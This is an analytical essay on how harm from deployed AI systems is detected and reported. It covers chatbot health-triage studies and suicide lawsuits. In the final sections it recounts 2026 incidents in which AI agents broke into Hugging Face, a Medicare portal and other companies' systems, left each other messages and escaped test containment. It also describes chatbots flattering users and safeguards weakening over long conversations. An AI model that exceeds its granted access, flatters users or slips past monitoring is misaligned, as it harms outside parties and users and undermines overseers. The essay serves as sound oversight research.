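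When a language model played the patient in place of the human participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the participants did. It also did well in different scenarios than people did, so a developer could not have used the simulation to find the dangerous cases.

This weakens several later studies, which mostly use written cases or simulated patients. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians diagnosed 48% of 60 difficult simulated cases and language models 27%, even though the models took about 12 turns on average and the physicians seven. A British team tested five free chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on invented patients with signs of sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night. Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului* reports that the chatbots always kept advising the patient to see a doctor when the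 patient agreed, but did so in 225 of 350 conversations when the patient played down the symptoms and refused tests. For a patient who had already fallen asleep at the wheel, they did so only 32% of the time. The first answer was right in these cases, so a reviewer who read only that answer would have approved it.

The most disputed test concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in 2026. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it written cases and found that it recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could treat at home. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect normal use, because people are supposed to ask follow-up questions and add context. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also argues that the format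 of the questions affects the measured failure rate. The objection is fair, but participants in the Oxford trial could send as many messages as they liked and still did badly. Repeating that trial with current models would do more to settle the dispute than testing another set of written cases.

### The benefits that case reports leave out

Eichenberger and her colleagues would have had nothing to publish if the man had asked the same question but not bought bromide. Case reports select for unusual harm, since a journal has little reason to print the story of someone who asked a chatbot about a rash and then saw a doctor. Newspapers sometimes report successes instead. Bean and colleagues cite a story about a child whose chronic pain ChatGPT explained after 17 doctors had failed to. Neither kind of story shows how often chatbots' health advice helps or harms people.

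Controlled studies do find benefits for some users. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students had some medical training to help them decide which suggestion fitted the case, a step that many of the Oxford participants got wrong. The cases were also hard for students. In one, nobody in the control group chose the correct diagnosis.

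A chatbot can also help by getting people to see a doctor. A resident physician writing for Johns Hopkins Medicine describes a patient who arrived with a chatbot's alarming recommendation about a mildly abnormal test result. The advice was excessive, but it had made the patient look at the result and ask about it.

### Having doctors review conversations

Doctors can recognise medical errors that patients miss, and in Google's study of AMIE, an experimental medical chatbot, a doctor followed every conversation live and could stop it. Between April and November 2025, 98 patients at a Boston clinic typed their symptoms and history to AMIE before an appointment. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, no conversation needed a safety stop, but the doctors flagged one hallucination and added clarifications in five cases.

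The study also found signs of benefit. In 33 of 44 responses, doctors who had read AMIE's summary before seeing the patient said it had helped them prepare. Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) reports that the doctors' final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases and among its first seven in 90%. One doctor thought a conversation was somewhat harmful because AMIE had listed lymphoma as a possibility and might have frightened the patient unnecessarily, a concern that a grader checking only for false statements would not raise.

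It is encouraging that none of the 98 conversations had to be stopped, but by the rule of 3/*n* for samples without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3%. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, pregnant patients and psychiatric complaints before anyone talked to AMIE. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that the study had no comparison group and that Google's parent company paid for it.

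Live supervision of this kind would be impossible for 40 million people a day, so a developer would have to take samples. Suppose one health conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous answer and a doctor needs five minutes to read a conversation. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer, doctors would have to read about 30,000 conversations, which would take 2,500 hours. *CARE-Bench* cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which fewer than one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions. A developer interested only in those would first have to filter out the rest. A grader could do this and choose the worrying conversations for doctors to read, but it would miss dangerous ones that look harmless, possibly including the question about chloride.

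### Asking patients what happened next

The most obvious gap in the logs is what happened to people afterwards. The public symptom checker Symptomate completed 116,890 assessments in 28 weeks of 2025, and its logs include what people said they intended to do about getting care, but not whether they did it or what a doctor then found (*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*). Research on chatbots often has the same limitation. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a study of self-diagnosis in which experts and laypeople agreed that only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers were correct, but the study did not measure how often anyone was misdiagnosed or treated late.

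A developer could ask users a week or a month later. The diary questionnaire in *More than Decision Support* (2026) asks patients how the chatbot's advice differed from their doctor's, which is much more informative than a thumbs-up given before they have seen a doctor. Sostav's *60% пользователей доверяют советам чат-ботов больше, чем врачам* reports some evidence that people change their minds. In a poll of Americans who use AI for health questions, 59% had later discovered that some of the information did not quite apply to them, and 49% had acted on it by then. The poll was commercial and relied on people's memories, so the percentages are weak evidence.

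Apple began a larger attempt in November 2026. According to WOKV's *Apple launches an AI health tool as part of a research study*, its study app answers health questions from medical literature, lets participants rate the answers and sends them occasional surveys. The project will last a year (AppleInsider, 2026), which is long enough for a poisoning like the bromide case to develop. But OpenEvidence, which supplies the medical research, will delete questions and answers within 24 hours. This helps protect privacy, but any later investigation would depend on what Apple or the participant had kept.

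The users whose answers matter most, those who were seriously harmed, are also the least likely to reply to a survey. A developer might survey 100,000 users, 100 of whom were seriously harmed. If 5% of those 100 reply and 20% of the others do, the developer receives five reports of harm among about 20,000 replies. The apparent rate is then one in 4,000, a quarter of the true rate, and the replies include nobody who died.

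### Clinicians and lawyers as reporters

Doctors see outcomes that a chatbot's logs don't record. They can test a patient's blood and recognise that the advice was wrong even when the patient still believes it. But they have to ask where the advice came from, and they may not report the case, since they already leave many side effects of ordinary drugs unreported. Doctors also see only the people who seek care, so case reports will miss anyone who stays at home on a chatbot's advice and recovers, or who dies there without telling anyone about the conversation.

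Psychiatric Times (August 2025), writing mainly about mental health, found no systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots and had to rely on anecdotes. Doctors could improve monitoring simply by asking patients for the conversation and, with their consent, sending it to the developer. Anthropic was able to rule out one suspected cause of Claude's poor answers in 2026 from just five session numbers. The main drawbacks would be the demand on doctors' time and the loss of patients' privacy, and the developer would still need to check whether the advice caused the harm or merely came before it.

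A lawsuit can link a chat log to what happened to the user, though slowly. On 22 July 2026 Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI over advice he says he received from GPT-4o in 2025. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT told him to stay at home and limit his movement because of dizzy spells, then said that a tenderness in his groin was probably not dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with blood clots in his lungs that nearly killed him. Doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused them.

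These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI replied that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. But unlike the doctors in the bromide case, Winters's lawyers can quote the chatbot's words. They claim that ChatGPT at first advised him to consult a medical professional but stopped over months of conversation. If that is right, a reviewer who sampled an early reply would have found nothing to report.

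## Harm that builds up over long use

Scott Winters says that ChatGPT's advice got worse over months of conversation. Matthew and Maria Raine made a similar claim in an earlier lawsuit over the death of their son Adam. Adam, who lived in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and within a few months he was telling it about his anxiety and his thoughts of suicide. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16, and his parents found the conversations when they searched his phone. They sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025.

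### What the Raines allege

The parents' lawyers allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt, and gave him information that helped him end his life. They also allege that OpenAI's software was recording the crisis. By their count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Fortune (2025) gave the same totals in its report on the lawsuit, but this does not independently confirm them.

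According to the complaint, fewer than half of the 377 flagged messages (181) scored above 50% confidence for self-harm. Only 23 scored above 90%, so a reviewer who saw only those would have had 23 messages from a period of several months. The trend was clearer than the individual scores. The complaint says the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Yet the last photograph Adam uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

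The scores come from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can also use. If the lawyers ran the conversations through it after Adam's death, the scores show what OpenAI could have noticed, but they don't show that its systems flagged the messages at the time.

Flags raised at the time would count as detection only if someone able to act had looked at them. If OpenAI first learned of the case from the lawsuit, its detection lag was about eight months from the first flagged messages in December. The parents lived with their son and could have acted much sooner, but they had no access to the record. If he had deleted the conversations, they might never have learned what ChatGPT told him.

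### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI answered the complaint in court on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its position that the full chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it.

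OpenAI also blamed what it called Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. Its terms of service prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide or self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The terms are a poor defence in one respect, since a person in crisis is unlikely to consult them.

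The two sides' counts can both be correct, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between. OpenAI says the complaint quotes selectively from the conversations, but the logs OpenAI submitted are sealed, so outsiders cannot check whether the rest of the conversations would change how the quoted passages read.

The case has moved slowly. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, grouped it with 11 other lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT and halted all 12 until a judge was assigned to handle them together. OpenAI supported the grouping and Matthew Raine opposed it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a round-up from autumn 2026, reports the Raines' allegations and OpenAI's denial but no verdict.

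Thubron reports that after the lawsuit was filed but before a verdict, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. A month later, the company relaxed some other restrictions on conversations about mental health.

### When every reply looks acceptable

A chatbot can do harm through a series of replies even when no single reply is a failure. For example, a user might complain about a different friend each week, and the chatbot might reply each time that it is reasonable to take some distance from people who hurt you. After three months, the user could have stopped seeing twelve friends and be talking mostly to the chatbot. A reviewer who read any one of the replies would probably approve it.

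The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide on 22 April 2026, claim that something like this happened to their son. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to their account, he had used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years, for subjects such as homework and classic cars. In January 2026 he began to read the Roman philosopher Marcus Aurelius and asked whether Stoicism was a cult. Over the next three months, the family alleges, ChatGPT led him to Nietzsche and nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death.

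The gradual part of the harm was hard to see, because a question about Nietzsche is ordinary and a grader that flagged it would also flag thousands of students. But the family also alleges that Mathias asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody told them. If that is right, this last warning was easier to detect.

These claims come from one side, but they concern a period after OpenAI had made most of its changes. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT more than two months before Mathias died, so that model's known tendency to flatter cannot explain the last conversations.

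A little arithmetic shows how much evidence a reviewer loses by scoring messages one at a time. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in serious danger, and a certain kind of bleak remark is twice as likely to come from such a user as from anyone else. Each remark then doubles the odds. After *n* remarks, the odds that the user is in danger are:

(1/999) × 2ⁿ

| Bleak remarks from the same user | Chance that the user is in danger |
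|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 15 | 97% |

A system that judged each remark separately would calculate a 0.2% chance fifteen times and never raise an alarm. The real chance would rise more slowly than in the table, because the remarks are not independent. Someone writing a novel about a depressed character might send all fifteen for the same harmless reason. Still, a system that considered the remarks together would have much more evidence to use.

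To detect harm that builds up over weeks, the developer has to link a person's conversations and keep a running estimate of their state of mind. That record is much more intrusive than a score for one message, and many users who want protection for their children would object to such a record of themselves. The methods that protect privacy best discard the link between a user's conversations. Clio, for example, would put the same user's troubles into separate clusters if they appeared in conversations about homework in January and philosophy in March. OpenAI's deployment study kept the earlier messages of each conversation but graded only the last reply.

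A lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, makes the same complaint about a user who was a danger to others. According to Hindustan Times, the suit claims that ChatGPT either "failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to recognise the threat.

### Safeguards that weaken

Long conversations can also make individual replies worse. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in a post, quoted by Edelson PC, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

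OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time", without giving a date. The lawyers take the wording as proof that the company hid a known danger. It shows that OpenAI knew before the post, but not whether it knew before April.

The complaint also compares two results from GPT-5's system card. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests about self-harm when each test was a single prompt, and 73.5% when the tests were conversations of several turns. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI had been testing for the wrong situation. That seems right, because single-prompt tests cannot detect a weakness that appears only later in a conversation. But length alone may not explain the whole drop of 26.5 points, since the multi-turn tests may also have contained harder requests.

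Frequent use would be risky even if the safeguards never weakened. Assume that a model gives a dangerous reply to one in 1,000 messages about self-harm, and that each reply is independent. A person who sends one such message has a 0.1% chance of getting a dangerous reply. For a person who sends 377, the number in the complaint, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.999³⁷⁷ = 31%

If a model fails in one of every 100 conversations about a subject, and the failures are independent, a person who has 400 such conversations has a 98% chance of encountering at least one failure. A failure rate that looks excellent in a test can therefore give poor protection to the few people who most need it, because they return to the subject every day.

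### How many users are in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress in their conversations in a given week. The number of people in each row below is based on an assumed total of about 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
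| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional attachment that harms health or relationships | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures are based on what people wrote to ChatGPT, and nobody examined the users, so the figures are not counts of diagnoses. They also do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because among 800 million people, some will be suicidal or psychotic in any week whatever software they use. ChatGPT may have helped some of them. To measure ChatGPT's effect, OpenAI would need a comparison, for instance between similar users who received different versions of the model.

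As with calculator hacking, a few false alarms can greatly inflate a percentage this small. If the method for detecting psychosis and mania missed nobody but wrongly flagged five users in every 10,000, the true share would be 0.02%. The method could also be missing people, because someone with a delusion may write about it calmly or not mention it to the chatbot. OpenAI produced the estimates from its own logs, and outsiders don't have the data to reproduce them.

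A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. With 1.2 million people mentioning suicide each week, the yearly total is somewhere between 1.2 million (the same people every week) and about 62 million (different people every week). Where it falls matters for what OpenAI should do, because a small group in lasting trouble needs a different response than a large group who each have one terrible week.

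If trained reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million users, a week's cases would take 100,000 hours, or 2,500 people working 40 hours each. That would be expensive but possible. However, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the other users would add nearly eight million cases a week, so the reviewers would spend most of their time on people who were in no danger. A false alarm could also do harm if it led to a call to a teenager's parents or the police.

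### Conversations that take over a user's judgement

Most harm from long use would be less severe than a crisis and harder to name. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service in *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of such harm so far, using a method that protects users' privacy. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could weaken a person's control over their own beliefs, judgements or actions.

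Researchers found three worrying patterns, among others, in Claude's behavior. Claude sometimes used emphatic, flattering language to confirm users' beliefs that others were persecuting them or that they were extraordinarily important. It gave definitive moral verdicts on people it knew only from the user's description. It also wrote entire personal messages that involved the user's values, and users then seemed to send them word for word.

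Severe forms occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. The rates were substantially higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and lifestyle. These rates measure only potential harm, since some people who asked for a verdict on their sister will have ignored it.

The rate per conversation is also hard to compare with OpenAI's rates per user. Suppose a hypothetical service has a million users who each have 240 conversations a year, and one conversation in 2,000 is disempowering. If the resulting 120,000 disempowering conversations a year are spread randomly across users, about 113,000 people have at least one, and nearly all of them have only one or two. If the conversations are instead concentrated among people who have 60 each, only 2,000 people are affected, but each is affected more than once a week on average.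 The second situation is probably worse, but researchers can't distinguish it from the first if they sample conversations without linking them to users.

*Who's in Charge?* also found that disempowerment potential became more common over time. Claude may have got worse, but people may also have started to bring it different problems. Suppose the rate is 2 per 1,000 in personal conversations and 0.2 per 1,000 in all others. If personal conversations grow from 10% to 20% of the total, the overall rate rises by almost half, from 0.38 to 0.56 per 1,000, even though the model has not changed. The extra cases are just as real for users, but they would mislead a developer looking for a faulty update.

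Users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more disempowerment potential. The ratings bias that hid the flattery in the April 2025 ChatGPT update therefore also appears in ordinary use of another company's model.

### Losing the habit of doing it oneself

Skill loss leaves even less evidence in the logs than flattery. If someone has Claude write every difficult message to their family, or fix every bug in their code, the messages are good and the code works. The user is satisfied, and a grader finds nothing wrong. The user may be getting worse at apologising or finding bugs, but this shows only when they have to do it without Claude.

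Losing a skill through long use of a tool is more clearly harmful when someone still needs the skill to supervise the tool. Few people regret that calculators have made them slower at long division, but a programmer who can no longer read code well will overlook more of a language model's mistakes. The share of mistakes that go unnoticed can therefore grow even if the model makes no more of them than before. Users would then report fewer mistakes, and the developer could take this for an improvement in the model.

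Comparing heavy users with light users is not enough to show that a chatbot caused a change, because the two groups can differ from the start. Suppose 20% of people are lonely, and 20% of lonely people become heavy users of a chatbot, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then a third of heavy users are lonely, but only 18% of light users are, even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. The same could happen with skill if weaker programmers rely on the chatbot more.

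A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning who uses the chatbot and how. The live experiment on flattery by Cheng and colleagues was randomised, but each person had only one conversation. To measure a slow effect, a trial has to last for weeks or months, test people without the tool at the end, and keep them from using other chatbots in the meantime. The models will probably have changed before the results are out.

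### How much has surfaced when the model is replaced

Harm that takes a long time to appear may outlast the model that caused it. A simple calculation shows by how much. Assume that a model serves for *T* months and causes the same amount of harm in each, and that the delay before a case surfaces follows an exponential distribution. This means that every hidden case has the same chance of surfacing in the next month, however long it has been hidden. If the median delay is *m* months, then *k* = ln 2 / *m*, and the share of the harm that has surfaced when the model is replaced is:

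1 − (1 − e^(−*kT*)) / (*kT*)

For a model that serves seven months and a median delay of 12 months, *kT* is about 0.40, and 18% of the model's harm is known when the developer retires it. It takes almost nine more months for that share to reach half.

| Median delay | Surfaced at replacement | A year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 12 months | 18% | 59% | 79% |
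| 36 months | 6% | 26% | 41% |

Seven months is not a short time for a model to stay in use, given that OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 within about four months. The 12-month median is an assumption, because nobody has measured how long this kind of harm takes to be recognised. Lawsuits give a few examples, but only of harm that someone has recognised. The Raines sued four and a half months after their son's death, and the Habibs about six months after theirs. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026 over her death earlier that year. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. Less dramatic harm probably takes longer to recognise, because a death is hard to overlook.

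The exponential distribution also overstates how quickly harm that builds up will surface, because it allows some cases to surface on the first day. If nothing can surface for the first three months, and cases then follow an exponential delay with a median of nine months, the overall median is still 12 months, but only 8% of the harm has surfaced by the time the model is replaced. The table also assumes that every case eventually surfaces. If half never do, all its percentages are halved.

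The delay also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a model caused 100 cases of harm a month and was replaced after seven months. By then, 124 of its 700 cases were known, or about 18 per month of service. Its successor causes 200 cases a month, but after three months 49 of its 600 cases are known, or about 16 per month. A manager comparing these figures would conclude that the new model was slightly safer. The comparison would be fair only if both models were judged at the same age, and the new one may also have been replaced by the time it is seven months old.

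Wentworth's worry about learning from failures applies to this kind of harm even if nobody hides anything. Developers can still learn from cases involving the old model if the new model shares the old model's faults and somebody has kept the records.

### Several models and other causes

Once a case surfaces, someone has to work out what the chatbot contributed to it. That is easier with a short fault such as Claude's stray Thai characters, where the cause and the symptom appear in the same reply. When harm builds up over months, the chatbot's contribution is harder to identify because both the model and the user's life change during that time.

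Adam Raine used ChatGPT from September 2024 to April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times in the model's first year without changing its name. The version known for flattering users played no part in his death, because OpenAI released it two weeks afterward. The milder version before it was in use for only the last few weeks of his life. Lawyers for other plaintiffs petitioned the Superior Court of California to group the lawsuits, arguing that the cases involved the same product and even the same version. The name users saw may have been the same, but the lawyers will need OpenAI's internal records to find out which model wrote each reply.

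People may also use more than one company's chatbot. OpenAI claims in its court filing that Adam had got information about suicide from at least one other AI platform and from a website. Each company sees only its own part of the user's history. Suppose someone sends twelve alarming messages a week, divided equally among three chatbots, and each company's system reacts only if it receives ten in a week. None will react, because each receives four. The companies could catch more of these cases by sharing what they know about individual users, but few people would want them to.

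Other risks make the cause harder still to establish. Suppose that in one year a certain crisis affects 12 of every 100,000 chatbot users, and would have affected ten of the same people without the chatbot. The ratio *R* of the two rates is 1.2, and the share of the users' crises that the chatbot caused is:

(*R* − 1) / *R* = 17%

Two of the 12 people would have been spared, but the statistics cannot show which two. A civil court generally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Statistics alone would meet that standard only if *R* were above 2, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could do a great deal of harm with a lower *R*.

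A court can learn more from the conversations than from the statistics. In the Raine case, the family's lawyers can point to particular replies and to what Adam did after them, and OpenAI can point to what he said about earlier years. If OpenAI's account is right, Adam had suicidal thoughts in those years, which makes it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. ChatGPT could still have made a difference, because people who are already in trouble may well be the ones a bad reply affects most.

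The growing number of lawsuits is weaker evidence of a pattern than it seems. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight American states sued the company on 14 October 2026. The states coordinated, share lawyers, and filed complaints with large identical passages, so the eight lawsuits are closer to one accusation than to eight independent ones. Plaintiffs can also make claims that others have failed to prove. In one case in the Hindustan Times round-up, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence.

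## AI agents on outside systems and the reporting of incidents

The people in those lawsuits had mostly used ChatGPT themselves or lived with someone who did, but in the summer of 2026, AI agents caused trouble for organisations that had not given them any task. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked into the systems of three companies. Anthropic disclosed these breaches in July, and the earliest dated from April. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May.

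*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. It submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

The OpenAI and Anthropic agents were being tested or trained, not working for customers. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often customers' agents do such things. But the systems the agents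 entered were real, and the developers had detailed logs of their actions.

| Incident | When it happened | First public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 3 to 5 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Late September, by Australia's prime minister | Over 3 months |
| Three companies, in Anthropic's tests | From April | July, by Anthropic | Over 3 months for the earliest |
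| Visa applications | May and August | October, by Anthropic | About 5 months for the earliest |

### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face noticed the attack within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent system". The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and analysed it largely with its own AI, but did not know whose agents were responsible. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

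The day after the announcement, OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents in a cybersecurity test, but nobody connected it to the attack. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and its investigators had found one of OpenAI's internal addresses. The companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

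OpenAI's detection lag was nine days, counting from 11 July, and its disclosure lag was one day. Hugging Face detected the attack sooner because it was defending its own systems and had good reason to look for intruders, but it could not easily have identified the attacker by itself. OpenAI had plenty of evidence that its agents had misbehaved but at first did not know whom they had harmed. Hugging Face announced the attack before it knew who was responsible, which probably helped OpenAI's staff understand what they had found.

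The nine days look less impressive because OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several of them and failed to act on others.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of the July response did not know about the messages |
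| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert, and evidence that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Staff took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 19 July | A third alert | Staff investigated and stopped the tests |

Someone observed the behaviour in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, and there was a record of it, but the information did not reach the people who needed it in July. The June responders knew that agents were exchanging messages. They saw a test behaving oddly inside a system meant to contain it, and could reasonably have thought that a test of hacking ability would produce such behaviour.

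The decision after 5 July to resume the cybersecurity tests is harder to defend. By then OpenAI's staff knew that agents had gained administrator powers over a service they were only supposed to use. The staff responsibly fixed the faults they had found and told the software's maker about the weakness, but the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day by another route.

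### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Nobody in Australia noticed the breach, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

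OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The detection lag was therefore up to 54 days, and the agency waited at least another 29 days to hear about it, 83 in all. (Counting from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to the Australian date of the email gives 84.)

The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. They rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived, so the government's internal delay was about a tenth of the total.

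ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave a similar reason to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact technical people, which he called "not good enough".

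Some checking is sensible, because a false report would waste the agency's time and could cause needless alarm. But Services Australia started with one email and confirmed the weakness in five days, including a weekend. It could have taken the portal offline in August if OpenAI had sent the same email earlier, with a warning that the facts were incomplete. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now send such early warnings, and that it had told the government of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours.

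Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Hugging Face had an attack on its production systems to investigate, whereas the portal apparently kept working. If an intruder copies some files and leaves, the owner may have as little reason to complain as a chatbot user who gets a plausible wrong answer.

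The organisation that suffered the breach also had reasons to keep it quiet. On 18 September, the day after briefing the minister's office, staff discussed whether OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The agency's security chief wrote that he would seek an agreement that neither side would publish without the other. The portal had already been offline for three days, so there was less need for secrecy to protect it during repairs. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told the public in late September, so the government was responsible for at least part of that last delay.

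### Logs that nobody had read

OpenAI found the Medicare breach afterwards, by searching old logs for behaviour like that in the Hugging Face attack. The record of the breach had existed since June, but nobody had read that part of the logs.

A computer writes a log automatically and with very little computing power, but reading one takes a person's time or much more computing power for a grader. OpenAI already had graders that read models' chains of thought, but says it had used them mainly on internal coding work and much less on research tests and training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in this less supervised research work, where OpenAI had also removed many of the usual safeguards.

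Information Age reports that OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated GPUs, costing more than $500,000 a day, to help review about 50 petabytes of data. If all of that were plain text, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 60 million years to read it.

Random sampling would probably not have found the breach either. The review covered billions of runs, and OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about incidents. If, for illustration, 200 of two billion runs affected an outside system, or one in ten million, a random sample of a million runs would probably include none of them. OpenAI would have to search every run, or start with those in which agents had tools that could reach other people's systems.

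Investigators also need some idea of what to look for. A grader that looks for wrong answers might approve a report on medical spending because its figures are correct, even if the agent had no right to see them. After July, OpenAI knew what kind of behaviour to describe to its graders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company extended its review back to November 2025.

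Other developers searched too, and Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that companies quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. The number of incidents made public in the autumn therefore depended partly on how hard companies looked. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach of an Australian government site. This is good evidence that no breach occurred if the search would have recognised one, but Anthropic did not tell the inquiry how often its search misses such breaches.

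### A public log

Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They had no access to OpenAI's records and reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, as described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

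These posts were public at the time, but hardly anybody visited the wiki, so an increase that would have been obvious on a busy site attracted little attention. By contrast, Grok's insults became known within hours because millions of people were reading X.

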